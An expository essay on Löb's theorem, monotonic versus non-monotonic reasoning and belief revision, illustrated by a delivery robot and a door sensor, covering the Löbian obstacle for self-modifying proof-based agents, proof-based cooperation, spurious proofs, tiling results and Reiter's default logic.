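# Monotonic provability and belief revision in embodied agents

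## Proofs, Löb's theorem and taking a belief back

A formal agent is a program that stores its beliefs as sentences in a logical language and reasons from them to choose its actions. In the strictest designs, it reasons only by proof and acts when it has proved that the action serves its goal. Adding an axiom never removes a theorem that has already been proved. An embodied agent, which senses and acts in a world it is part of, can't count on its beliefs about that world being as permanent, because it forms them from incomplete evidence. It sometimes concludes wrongly that a door is open, for example, and then has to give up that belief, which is called retraction. Belief revision is the larger task of changing a whole body of beliefs to take in information that may contradict it.

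Two bodies of work bear on the design of such an agent. The first began in logic in 1952, when Leon Henkin asked what follows about a sentence that is equivalent to its own provability. Martin Löb answered three years later, and his result limits what a theory can prove about its own reliability (the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives the history). The second began in artificial intelligence. In the 1970s Marvin Minsky argued in *A Framework for Representing Knowledge* that traditional logic copes badly with realistic problems because it is a poor tool for representing approximate solutions. By 1980 researchers had several formal systems in which a reasoner could withdraw a conclusion. Together, the two bodies of work raise the question of whether an agent that works by proof needs another part that can take conclusions back, and whether that part would be enough.

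### A robot, a door and a sensor

Suppose a delivery robot has to reach an office at the far end of a corridor at ten o'clock. The corridor has a door that is open for 90% of working hours. The robot's sensor reads "open" or "closed" and is wrong once in 20 readings, whether the door is open or closed. At five to ten, before the door is in range, the robot adopts the belief that the door will be open at ten and plans its route accordingly. At ten, the sensor reads "closed".

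Out of 1,000 such deliveries, the door is open on 900, and on 45 of those the sensor wrongly reads "closed". The door is closed on the other 100, and the sensor correctly reads "closed" on 95 of those. The sensor therefore reads "closed" on 140 deliveries, and the door is open on 45 of them. The probability that the door is open was 90% at 9:55 and is now about 32%. A sensible robot stops relying on the belief that it is open, although about one time in three that belief will be true. If the sensor's errors are independent, a second "closed" reading lowers the probability to about 2.4%. If the second reading is "open" instead, it exactly cancels the first and restores the 90%, so the robot may soon have to take back its retraction.

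The calculation is easy because the example supplies the error rates. Real agents have to work out how far to trust new information. In *Logic for a Lifetime*, Perlis (1994) accepts a television meteorologist's figure for last night's low without a thought. But when his four-year-old son announces that Bill Clinton is six feet eight, he rejects the claim, because the boy exaggerates and because the news would have reported that a president was so tall. To judge the second report, Perlis had to use much of what he already believed about the world. He concludes that an agent cannot stop reasoning while it adds new data and resume afterwards.

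### Theories, proofs and contradictions

A formal theory consists of a language, a set of axioms and rules of inference. A proof is a finite list of lines, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule, and a theorem is the last line of a proof. The results below also require that a computer can check whether a list is a proof. The standard example of such a theory is Peano arithmetic, or PA, whose axioms describe zero, the step from one number to the next, addition, multiplication and mathematical induction. Dowek (2023), in *Teaching Gödel's incompleteness theorems*, calls PA a natural choice because it is already strong enough to represent every computable function. The notation PA ⊢ A means that PA proves the sentence A.

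A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction (written ⊥). Consistency matters because in classical logic a contradiction proves every sentence, which is called the principle of explosion. Suppose a theory proves both "the door is open" and "the door is not open". The first sentence implies "the door is open or the building is on fire", since an "or" sentence is true if either half is. The second sentence rules out "the door is open", so the building must be on fire. The same two steps can prove any other sentence. If a robot entered both its old belief and the conflicting belief from a new reading as axioms, it could prove that it should go through the door and also that it should drive down the stairs.

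Consistency is also weaker than truth. A robot whose only axiom is "the door is open at ten" has consistent beliefs even if the door is closed at ten.

### Monotonic consequence

A consequence relation is monotonic if whatever follows from a set of premises Γ also follows from every set that includes Γ. Proof in PA is monotonic because adding premises does not invalidate any line of an existing proof.

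Everyday reasoning is often non-monotonic, meaning that an added premise can remove a conclusion. In Minsky's example, a person who hears that Tweety is a bird infers that Tweety can fly, then withdraws the inference after learning that Tweety is an ostrich. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) describes these as inferences that a reasoner draws while reserving the right to retract them.

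An agent that reasons in a monotonic logic can still drop a premise. If the robot deletes "the door is open" from its premises, it also loses every conclusion that depended on that sentence, and the logic remains monotonic. But the logic gives no guidance on when to delete a premise or which one to delete.

An agent may give a different answer on Tuesday than on Monday because it has gained a premise or because it has had more time to think. Monotonicity is a claim only about the first case. Dowek describes a simple way to search for a proof of A, which is to generate candidates in order and test each one. If a proof exists, the search eventually finds it; if none exists, the search never ends, and no program can tell in every case which will happen. So a robot working from the same axioms has found more theorems by evening than it had by noon. The extra time never removes a theorem, but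 it can make the robot give up a belief, either because it took "no proof so far" to mean "false" and then finds a proof, or because the search turns up a contradiction among premises that had looked harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this kind of retraction, which comes from further analysis of old information, from the kind caused by new information.

Perlis thinks the real problem with traditional logic concerns time, and that Minsky blamed the wrong feature. On his account, its worst fault as a model of an agent is omniscience. The idealised reasoner believes every consequence of its axioms at once, so a single contradiction leaves it believing everything, with no useful distinctions from which to recover. People either fail to notice the contradiction or do something about it. This is a strong objection to the idealisation, but it hardly makes retraction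 less important. Perlis's own examples include two people who have to give up a belief. One finds that a lock does not open to the combination he remembers. The other sees a log in the woods, decides he has walked in a circle, and then notices that the flowers on it look larger.

The world may also have changed. If a caretaker shuts the door at half past ten, the belief that it was open at ten may still be true. A robot that timestamps its sentences can add "closed at 10:30" without contradicting "open at 10:00". Timestamps don't help in the corridor example, because the belief and the reading concern the same door at the same moment, and one of them is false.

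(Provability logicians also call the modal rule that leads from A → B to □A → □B "monotonic", which is a different matter from the effect of added premises.)

### The provability operator

The symbol □ in that rule stands for provability. Kurt Gödel's method assigns a number to every formula and every proof, so that "this list of lines is a proof of that formula" becomes a relation between numbers, which PA can express. For a sentence A, let □A be the arithmetical sentence that some number codes a correct PA proof of A. The provability operator □ has three properties, the derivability conditions:

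- Necessitation: if PA ⊢ A, then PA ⊢ □A.
- Distribution: PA ⊢ □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- Positive introspection: PA ⊢ □A → □□A.

Necessitation holds because a proof is a finite object and checking it is a calculation that PA can carry out. Distribution holds because a proof of A → B and a proof of A can be joined and extended with a line for B. Positive introspection is necessitation proved as a theorem inside PA.

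Necessitation applies only to theorems, so A → □A does not follow from it. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that many true arithmetical sentences are not provable in PA.

The converse, □A → A, means that if PA proves A, then A is true. Every sentence of this form is true, because everything PA proves is true of the natural numbers. But by Löb's theorem, PA can prove □A → A only if it already proves A.

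### Löb's theorem, line by line

The proof also needs the diagonal lemma, which states that for any property arithmetic can express, there is a sentence S that PA proves equivalent to "S has the property". Given a sentence A, applying the lemma to the property "if this is provable, then A" yields a sentence L that PA proves equivalent to □L → A.

L has an informal counterpart in Curry's paradox, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) illustrates with "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". If we assume the sentence is true, then the conditional it expresses holds and its condition is met, so Santa Claus exists. This shows that if the sentence is true, Santa Claus exists. But that is the sentence itself, so it is true, and Santa Claus exists. Löb's argument has the same structure, with "provable" in place of "true".

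Assume that PA ⊢ □A → A. The aim is to show that PA ⊢ A. Each line below is a theorem of PA.

1. L ↔ (□L → A), by the diagonal lemma.
2. L → (□L → A), which is one half of line 1.
3. □(L → (□L → A)), by necessitation from line 2.
4. □L → □(□L → A), by distribution from line 3.
5. □(□L → A) → (□□L → □A), by distribution.
6. □L → (□□L → □A), from lines 4 and 5.
7. □L → □□L, by positive introspection.
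8. □L → □A, from lines 6 and 7.
9. □A → A, by assumption.
10. □L → A, from lines 8 and 9.
11. L, from line 10 and the other half of line 1.
12. □L, by necessitation from line 11.
13. A, from lines 10 and 12.

The proof uses the assumption only at line 9. Without it, the argument gets no further than line 8, "if L is provable, so is A", which is harmless. Curry's paradox needs no assumption at the corresponding step, because what a true sentence says is the case. With provability the step has to be assumed, so the result is a theorem rather than a paradox.

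Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows by taking A to be ⊥. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ is another way to write ¬□⊥, the statement that PA proves no contradiction. By Löb's theorem, if PA proves that statement, then PA proves ⊥. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove its own consistency. A consistent PA also cannot prove every instance of the soundness schema □A → A. This becomes an obstacle when an agent that acts on proofs has to trust a successor.

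No other principle of the same kind weakens this result. Robert Solovay showed in 1976 that a modal logic called GL, which adds Löb's theorem as an axiom to the basic logic of □, yields every principle about provability that PA can prove in the language of □ and the ordinary connectives. A computer can decide in finite time whether any given formula belongs to GL.

According to Arbital's *Löb's theorem*, the theorem also applies outside PA, to every predicate that satisfies the derivability conditions. Sevilla Molina, in *Provability predicate*, defines a provability predicate by those conditions. A belief operator can also satisfy them. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, applies Raymond Smullyan's parallel between systems that prove sentences and reasoners who believe them to KD45, the standard logic of belief. Let B mean "the agent believes that". KD45 satisfies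 all three conditions, and one of its theorems is that the agent never believes a contradiction, written ¬B⊥ or equivalently B⊥ → ⊥. By necessitation, the agent believes this theorem. If the agent can also form sentences like L, Löb's theorem then gives B⊥, so the logic is inconsistent. Ahrenbach avoids this by weakening the axioms. A designer could instead prevent the agent from forming self-referential sentences, but Ahrenbach objects that such an agent would no longer resemble a human reasoner.

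### Why Löb's theorem and monotonicity are separate

PA is monotonic and Löb's theorem applies to it, but these are separate properties, and an agent that gave up one would not necessarily escape the other. Löb's theorem concerns a single, fixed theory. The ingredients Ahrenbach lists for its proof are the self-referential sentence, distribution, positive introspection and necessitation. The ordinary logic that joins the lines of the proof is monotonic, but the proof never adds a premise and compares the results.

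Each property can also occur without the other. The modal logic S4 is monotonic, satisfies all three derivability conditions, and has □A → A as an axiom for every A. Löb's theorem fails for S4 because S4 proves □⊥ → ⊥ but does not prove ⊥. This is possible because L cannot be constructed in S4's language.

Suppose instead that the robot reasons at five to ten from PA together with the sentence "the door is open at ten". When the sensor reads "closed", the robot replaces that sentence with "the door is closed at ten". The robot as a whole is non-monotonic, because a new input removed a conclusion. But the theory it uses at each moment contains PA and has its own provability operator, and Löb's theorem holds for both the old theory and the new one. Revising its belief about the door does not make the robot any better able to prove that its current theory is consistent.

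### Core, layer and the meaning of "need"

An agent's Löbian core is its fixed deductive part, whose provability operator meets the derivability conditions. A non-monotonic layer adopts conclusions that the core does not prove and can drop them later. In the corridor, "the door is open at ten" belongs in the layer. The core might prove from the floor plan that if the door is open, the trip takes four minutes. No sensor reading can overturn that conditional, but the agent can keep the plain conclusion that the trip takes four minutes only while it believes the door is open.

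The claim that an embodied agent needs such a layer may mean only that the agent cannot avoid retracting beliefs. This is true of the robot as described, because it will sooner or later get a reading that counts heavily against a belief with a one in ten chance of being false. A robot could instead keep only a probability that the door is open, with no flat belief to retract. Its probability would still fall from 90% to 32%, and it might choose a different route as a result.

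The claim may also be that retraction requires a special logic, which is less clear. An ordinary deductive system can prove "on the evidence up to 9:55, the probability that the door is open is 90%", and later "on the evidence up to 10:00, it is 32%". Both remain theorems, and the robot acts on the most recent one. Some systems do build retraction into the consequence relation. One method for inconsistent information, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, forms every largest consistent selection from the premises and accepts only what follows from all of them. Suppose one porter reports "the door is open and the lift works", another reports "the door is closed and the lift works", and the robot's own log contains "the battery is full". There are two largest consistent selections, each with one porter's report and the log entry. It follows that the lift works and the battery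 is full, but nothing follows about whether the door is open, and the contradiction does not make every statement provable. If a new premise "the battery is not full" arrives, some selections contain it in place of the log entry, and the conclusion about the battery disappears even though no premise has been deleted.

The door example does not support the most ambitious claim, that the layer would cure the core's limits. However well the robot handles its sensor, PA proves no more about itself. The layer could adopt "the core is consistent" as an unproved assumption and retract it if a contradiction turned up. This may be a reasonable assumption for an agent, and the robot could plan on it as it plans on its belief about the door. But if the designer makes the assumption an axiom of the core, the result is a new theory with a new provability operator. The new theory proves that the old one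 is consistent but, if it is itself consistent, cannot prove its own consistency.

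## An agent that acts only on what it can prove

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff circulated a draft about AI systems that rewrite their own code. Their agent has a deductive core and no layer. It has one fixed theory T and a goal G, and it performs an action only after proving in T that the action achieves G. Building a new agent and replacing its own program both count as actions. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted to know whether such an agent can approve a successor of the same design. If it can, the design "tiles", meaning that it repeats from one generation to the next.

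Yudkowsky wants proofs because small risks accumulate over many rewrites, as he explains in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post that announced the draft. If each rewrite has an independent 1% chance of a fatal mistake, the chance of getting through 100 rewrites is about 37%. A chain of proofs has no such risk per step, because whatever follows from true axioms is true. He grants that first-order logic describes most of the world poorly, but he mainly has in mind the inside of a computer chip, where events are close to deterministic.

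### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose the delivery robot is considering a rewrite that would give it a faster route planner. The new robot will use the same theory T and the same rule for acting. The old robot can't list everything the new one will do, since a planner whose every move it could predict would be no improvement. It has to reason from the new robot's rule instead:

1. If the new robot performs an action b, it has found a proof in T that b achieves G. (The old robot can prove this by reading the new one's code.)
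2. So if the new robot performs b, then □(b achieves G).
3. If □(b achieves G), then b achieves G.
4. So if the new robot performs b, then b achieves G.

Line 3 is the soundness schema, applied to every action the new robot might take. By Löb's theorem, T proves an instance only if T already proves that b achieves G, so the old robot can't get past line 2. If the designer adds the whole schema to T as an axiom, worded so that it also covers proofs that use the new axiom, T proves its own consistency and is therefore inconsistent. The robot can then prove that any action achieves G. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this problem the Löbian obstacle.

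The obstacle is that the old robot can't endorse in advance whatever T will prove. If someone gives it a finished T-proof that turning left achieves G, it can still check the proof and turn left.

Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, found the same obstacle in an agent with a more practical design. A clever but untrusted component, the suggester, proposes an action along with a proof that its expected utility is at least that of a default action, such as doing nothing. If a verifier finds the proof valid, the agent takes the proposed action, and otherwise it takes the default. Anyone who believes T's theorems can see that this agent never does worse than the default. But the agent can't use that argument to approve a successor with the same design, because the argument assumes that T is sound. If the designer added the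 schema anyway, then by Löb's theorem T would prove that every action open to the successor is at least as good as the successor's default, and hence that the default is the worst policy available.

They found another problem with Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a proposed program that rewrites itself once it has proved that doing so is better than carrying on unchanged. The machine can't prove that its theory is consistent, and an inconsistent theory would let it approve any policy, including the best one. It therefore can't rule out that carrying on unchanged would lead to the best possible result, so it can't prove that a rewrite would be strictly better.

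### Weaker successors and the ways round them

An agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let T0 be a trusted theory, let T1 be T0 plus the soundness schema for T0, let T2 be T1 plus the schema for T1, and so on. An agent using T7 can complete the argument above for a successor using T6. That successor can approve one using T5, but after seven rewrites the agent uses T0 and can't approve another successor this way. Starting at an infinite level only postpones the problem, because each successor must still use a lower level and every descending sequence of levels is finite.

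The lower theories also prove less. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching tree that grows new ones after each cut, and every strategy eventually wins. PA can prove this for hydras of any particular height, but proving it for all heights at once requires a stronger theory, such as PA plus its own soundness schema.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two technical ways to stop the decline. One is an infinite sequence of theories in which each has a soundness schema for the next one up. Without some restriction this fails, because raising every index by one turns any proof in T0 into a proof in T1, so a schema for T1 amounts to a schema for T0 itself. The draft therefore makes the schema in each theory Tn apply only if the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, a standard theory of sets. If ZF is consistent, this condition holds for every n, and a calculation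 can confirm it for any given n. But T0 can't prove that it holds for all n, which blocks the index-raising argument. The drawback is that T0 proves that some number does encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF. An agent using T0 would have a mathematical belief that is almost certainly false and that it could not retract.

The other way adds a constant k to the language without fixing its value. If the successor proves an action safe for k steps, the parent may conclude that it is safe for k − 1 steps, provided k is above zero. The theory stays consistent however large k is, so people outside the system can treat the guarantee as lasting as long as they like. But it is hard to say what k means to the agent, whose trust in its successor depends on a countdown of unknown length.

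Fallenstein and Soares think a later result of Fallenstein's is more promising. It provides an infinite sequence of theories that prove only truths, and each theory proves the next one sound for a restricted class of sentences. These sentences say that something holds at every time t, where a computer can check each t separately. "Up to time t, the AI does not destroy the world" has the right form if the environment is computable. Each rewrite moves the agent to a later theory, and the sequence never ends, so the agent can justify rewrites indefinitely. Comparisons of expected utility can also fit the form. If the utility at each step lies between 0 and 1 and later steps are discounted at a known rate, the unexamined remainder of the sum has a known maximum. The comparison then becomes a claim about every finite stretch of time. A claim that something will eventually happen does not have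 the right form.

Ahrenbach's weakened logic avoids the obstacle in another way, by describing agents who do not always know whether they know something. That is plausible for a person but impossible for the agent in the draft, because provability in T satisfies positive introspection whether or not the designer wants it to.

### The procrastination paradox

Fallenstein and Soares also describe a case in which the obstacle protects the agent. The agent wants a button pressed and doesn't care when. At each moment it can press the button or do nothing, and if it does nothing, it will be in the same situation a moment later. It reasons that its later self will either press the button or have found a proof that the button will still get pressed eventually. It concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it doesn't need to press it now. The same reasoning applies at every later moment,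 so the agent never presses the button.

If the designer has added the soundness schema to the agent's theory, this reasoning becomes a formal proof. If the agent uses ZFC, a standard set theory that includes ZF, the proof fails where the agent relies on its later self, so the agent presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares describe the Löbian obstacle as ZFC's solution to the paradox. Any remedy for the obstacle must therefore allow the harmless route planner without allowing endless delay. Fallenstein and Soares think the problem will remain even if agents stop using formal proofs, because a probabilistic system that Paul Christiano and colleagues designed to avoid the obstacle runs into almost the same paradox.

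### Cooperation by proof

Löb's theorem can also help an agent that acts on proofs. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Say each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1 point instead of the 2 they would get by cooperating. Mihaly Barasz and colleagues (2014) considered programs that play this game and can read each other's source code. Suppose each program cooperates if it can prove in PA that the other cooperates, and otherwise defects.

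This looks circular, since each program's cooperation seems to depend on the other's. Let A be "the first program cooperates" and B be "the second program cooperates".

1. A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A, by reading the source code.
2. If □(A and B), then □A and □B.
3. If □A and □B, then B and A, by line 1.
4. So □(A and B) → (A and B), and PA proves this.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B", so both programs find their proofs and cooperate.

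Line 4 is an instance of the soundness schema. The approving robot could not prove the instance it needed, but here PA proves the instance from the programs' code, so by Löb's theorem PA also proves that the programs cooperate. The two programs can have different code, as long as each follows the rule. Neither can be exploited, because each cooperates only after proving that the other will, and what PA proves is true.

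This works only because the programs can't disregard a proof they have found. If the first program could find a proof of B and later disregard it, □B would no longer guarantee A, and line 3 would fail. The second program can rely on the first because a proof determines what the first will do. Adding a layer that can overrule the core removes some of this predictability.

### Adding observations

So far the agent has reasoned only about programs. Suppose the robot's theory now includes the axiom "the door is open at ten", and at ten the sensor reads "closed".

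If the robot adds "the door is closed at ten" as another axiom, the principle of explosion lets it prove that every action achieves G. It still acts, performing whichever action it first finds a proof for, because its rule for acting doesn't require it to check whether the opposite action also has a proof. In Fallenstein and Soares's design, the verifier would approve anything the suggester proposed.

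The robot could instead add only "the sensor read 'closed' at ten". That is true and consistent with its other axioms, but it implies nothing about the door, so the robot still proves that the door is open. If the old axiom were deleted, the robot could not prove whether the door is open or closed. An axiom that the door is closed whenever the sensor reads "closed" would let it prove that the door is closed, but in the corridor that axiom would be false on 45 of the 140 deliveries where that reading occurs. The designer could make an exception for faulty readings, but then the robot would have to prove that this reading was not faulty, and none of its axioms bear on that.

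The agent can respond to a reading without adding an axiom. In Fallenstein and Soares's model, the theory defines a function EU(o, a), the expected utility of taking action a after observing o. Suppose getting through the door is worth 1, finding it closed is worth 0, and the default, a detour that always arrives a little late, is worth 0.8. With no reading, the corridor is worth 0.9, so the robot can prove that the corridor is at least as good as the detour. After a reading of "closed", the corridor is worth about 0.32, no such proof exists, and the robot takes the detour. It has changed its plan without losing a theorem, because each theorem already specified the observation it applied to.

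But the function contains almost everything the agent assumes about its environment, and the designer has to write it beforehand. If dust gets into the sensor and makes it err once in three readings, T still proves the old figures. The designer can also build uncertainty about the error rate into the function, so that the robot learns the new rate, but this helps only with errors the designer thought to include. In an unfamiliar building, the robot may need to change the function itself, and it would have to approve that rewrite.

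Adding axioms also changes which theory the robot's □ refers to. Let r be the sentence "the sensor read 'closed' at ten". Before the reading, □A means that T proves A. Afterwards the robot reasons in T + r, so □A has to mean that T + r proves A. Every proof in T is also a proof in T + r, so if T could prove the soundness schema for T + r, it could also prove the schema for T, which Löb's theorem rules out. A robot that stores its readings as axioms therefore faces the obstacle even if it never changes its code. One commenter on *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* remarks that any agent that takes in information is implicitly modifying itself all the time.

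The descending sequence of theories still works when a sensor reading r is added as an axiom, provided that the successor's theory is one level lower, as usual. T6 + r proves A exactly when T6 proves "if r, then A". An agent using T7 can therefore prove that whatever its successor derives in T6 + r is true if r is true. If r records what the sensor reported, its truth requires only that the robot's memory works, whereas the truth of "the door is closed" would require the sensor to be right. As before, dropping an axiom about the door does not remove the obstacle.

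Monotonicity lets the verifier accept help from an untrusted suggester, because a valid proof stays valid whatever the suggester has left out. A probability, however, can change when omitted evidence is added. In the corridor, a suggester that passed on a "closed" reading and withheld a later "open" one would leave the verifier believing that the door had a 32% chance of being open, when the full evidence gives 90%. A commenter on the announcement argues that the separation between suggester and verifier won't work for agents that maximise expected utility, because probabilistic reasoning is not monotonic.

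### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can also go wrong even if its theory is consistent and its axioms are true. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent that can take either a $5 note or a $10 note and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own source code and that of its world, which pays out whatever the agent takes. It searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the 5 I get x, and if I take the 10 I get y", with x greater than y. If it finds one, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10.

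One such statement is "if I take the 5 I get 5, and if I take the 10 I get 0". Call it P.

1. Suppose P is provable. If the search is long enough, the agent finds a proof and takes the 5.
2. It then gets 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. It does not take the 10, so the second half is also true, because in classical logic a conditional with a false condition is true.
4. So if P is provable, P is true, and the agent's theory proves this.
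5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable, and the agent takes the 5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. In this simple world, the agent gets the $10 if it searches for short proofs first, but spurious proofs can be short too, and making the world harder to predict barely lengthens them.

Retraction does not help, because P is true and the agent has nothing false to retract. The agent's theory also proves "if I take the 10 I get 10", but this doesn't contradict P, because the two conditionals together imply only that the agent won't take the 10. No observation will count against P, since the agent never finds out what taking the 10 would have brought. The agent's mistake is to use P, which is true only because of the agent's own choice, to predict what the other choice would lead to. A non-monotonic layer could stop the agent from acting on such conditionals, but the designer would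 have to specify which ones to block, and how to do that is an unsolved problem.

Uncertainty alone doesn't fix this. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can make the same mistake within the 95%. Or suppose an agent always takes the left path and believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It will expect going right to end badly because it assumes it would be damaged. A better approach is to have the agent occasionally try each action at random. If it plays enough similar games, it sees that taking the 10 yields 10, and a layer that learns from experience can use these results to correct the agent's low estimate.

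The agent could also follow a rule of taking any action it proves it will not take. As long as its theory is consistent, it then never finds such a proof. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) presents this as a dilemma, because an agent without the rule is open to spurious proofs about its own actions, while an agent with it fails the troll bridge problem. In a simple version, a troll destroys a bridge if the agent crosses it and the agent's theory is inconsistent. Suppose the theory proves that crossing ends badly. If the agent crosses anyway, it has proved either that it would not cross or that crossing ends well, and since it does cross, either proof makes its theory inconsistent. The troll then destroys the bridge, so crossing does end badly. By Löb's theorem, the theory proves that crossing ends badly, so the agent does not cross, even though the bridge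 is safe if the theory is consistent.

### Whether the agent has to prove its own soundness

Some critics deny that the Löbian obstacle is a problem. They point out that every agent that acts on proofs already relies on its logic. A robot that turns left because it has proved that turning left works has not first proved that its proofs are reliable, and it never could. It relies on them when it applies its theorems to actual corridors and doors, and it can rely in the same way on a T-proof from a successor. These critics reject any definition of trust under which an agent fails to trust itself. They add that no theorem could show that the logic fits the world. A chess program that doesn't know about castling can reason without error and still be wrong about the game. An agent therefore has to test its reasoning against experience and, when a test fails, adjust its logic or the meaning it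 gives its symbols.

Defenders of the original analysis ask what the agent is supposed to do differently. If the designer adds the reliance to the theory as an axiom, the new theory proves that the old one is sound but doesn't prove its own soundness. If the reliance stays outside the theory and the rule for acting doesn't change, the robot still refuses the new route planner, because it may build a successor only after proving in T that doing so achieves G.

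*Trusting Yourself (Formally)*, a forum post on the same problem, led to a similar exchange. The post describes an agent that could save energy by replacing its deduction engine with a random guesser. A commenter suggests that the agent can deduce that guessing would lead to worse choices. The reply is that calling the engine useful means claiming that if the engine ranks box A above box B, then A is better. By Löb's theorem, an engine that proved this claim would also prove that A is better, whatever the boxes contained. The commenter then asks why the agent may deduce consequences directly when it chooses a box but must first certify the engine when it chooses whether to keep it. This is a good question if the agent can work out the engine's output. If it can't, it needs a general claim about outputs it hasn't seen, and Löb's theorem applies to that claim.

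An agent can act on proofs without proving them reliable, as the critics say, and a different rule for building successors uses this. Call an agent licensed if every ordinary action it takes has a T-proof that the action is safe, and every successor it builds has a T-proof that the successor is licensed. The definition refers to itself, but only inside "has a T-proof", so the diagonal lemma allows it. Under the new rule, the robot may build any successor that it can prove to be licensed. It can prove this of a robot with the same theory and rules by reading the code, without needing the soundness schema. If T's theorems are true, every robot in the line acts safely. The robots can't prove this, so the designer has to believe it for them. The basic idea of proving that there will be safety proofs, instead of proving safety, is more than a decade old.

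The rule works for the goal of never doing harm but not for the goal of getting the button pressed. Suppose an agent counts as "seeing to the button" if it presses the button or builds a successor that T proves will see to the button. A robot that only builds copies of itself then sees to the button if and only if T proves that it does. Henkin asked about sentences of this kind in 1952, and they are provable by Löb's theorem. T therefore proves that the robot sees to the button, although neither the robot nor any of its copies ever presses it.

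Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) considers restricting what the successor may do. Weaver finds the question of trust much easier if the successor may only prove theorems than if it may also act. For a self-modifying machine, the restriction could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

### "Understanding Trust"

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) replace proof with expected utility. They say an agent trusts its later self if it does not prefer to modify that self when given the chance. A design tiles if earlier stages of the agent trust later ones in this sense. They build on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning.

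Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. Such an agent never replaces its initial probabilities. When it observes something, it chooses the response it would have wanted to commit to beforehand. In the corridor, the robot would choose at ten the response to a "closed" reading that does best by the probabilities it held at 9:55, so it would take the detour. Like the function EU(o, a), this makes behaviour depend on evidence without the agent having to withdraw anything.

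In one version of the theory, the agent chooses a complete policy, a response to every possible observation, in a single calculation. Under this version's tiling theorem, if the world rewards agents only for their outward behaviour, any policy that involves self-modification is worth exactly as much as the policy that behaves the same way without it. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because no stage of the agent ever has to trust another, and because no realistic agent could plan its whole life at once. They want a result in which the agent does not know what its later self will do.

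The other version chooses a response to one observation at a time, which can go wrong when choices have to match. Suppose the agent must press a red or a green button on two occasions, and on the second it can't remember what it pressed on the first. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing for a mixture. If it believes the chance that it presses red on the other occasion is more than two in three, pressing red is the better choice, and it may end up with $5. An agent with this problem has a reason to rewrite itself. The theorem for this version therefore assumes that the agent doesn't expect its choices to fail to coordinate in this way. It also assumes that the agent knows its own decision rule, and that each self-modification changes its response to exactly one observation and forces no further modifications.

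The most demanding assumption, which they call Faith in Joint Argmax, is that the agent expects its future choice to be worth at least as much as the best action it could name now, even if it doesn't yet know what it will choose. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and they call it almost a violation of their own requirement. A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, allows the agent's estimate to be off by some amount. The error doesn't grow through the proof, so the agent never prefers a self-modification by more than that amount. To rule out self-modification altogether, the error would have to shrink to zero as the agent learns, uniformly across all the modifications it might consider.

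Demski and colleagues call their results mathematical sketches, and the largest gap they leave concerns an agent that needs time to think. Before it has done much reasoning, its probabilities for mathematical statements can be almost arbitrary, and an updateless agent would be permanently bound by commitments based on them. Demski and colleagues want the agent to act as though it had updated whenever that is to its advantage, and they illustrate this with a bet on a biased coin. If the coin lands heads, a perfect predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, provided the agent would have paid on heads. The agent sees some practice tosses before the bet. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after those particular tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the bias and agree to pay if the chance of heads is below 10/11. If the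 predictor averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and pay.

They have not yet found conditions that make an agent treat its own reasoning this way. One difficulty is defining what counts as an observation when a belief changes through thought alone. They suggest treating the agent's entire belief state as the observation, but a full description of that state is far larger than any statement to which the agent has assigned a probability.

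A commenter on *seeking collaborators*, a post about this line of research, accepts that the Löbian obstacle matters for systems that improve themselves to superintelligence, but would prefer work on a less ambitious goal: learning systems that can become very capable beneath a fixed top level. Such an agent would never have to approve a change to its own top level.

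## A robot that reasons by default

An agent that acts only on proofs can't conclude from a "closed" reading that the door is closed, because none of its axioms rules out a faulty reading. People often draw such conclusions by assuming that things are normal until they learn otherwise. In the late 1970s, several researchers tried to formalize this kind of reasoning in logic. Reiter (1979) proposed one of the best-known systems in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, and the journal version followed in 1980. He regards a default conclusion as a belief that an agent may modify or reject after later observations.

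### Default logic

A default is a rule, written A : B / C, with a prerequisite A, a consistency condition B and a conclusion C. It lets the robot conclude C if the robot accepts A and if B is consistent with everything it accepts. Let h be "ten o'clock falls in working hours" and o be "the door is open at ten". The robot's rule about the door is then h : o / o. A default theory combines a set of such rules with a set W of sentences that the robot treats as certain.

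The definition looks circular, since what the robot accepts depends on which defaults it has applied, and which defaults it may apply depends on what it accepts. Reiter's solution is to guess the final set of beliefs and check the guess. Given a guess S, let Γ(S) be the smallest set that

- contains W,
- contains everything that follows from it in classical logic, and
- contains C for every default A : B / C such that it contains A and ¬B does not follow from S.

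The guess S serves only to test consistency. If Γ(S) = S, then S is a fixed point of Γ and is called an extension, meaning a set of beliefs the robot may reasonably hold.

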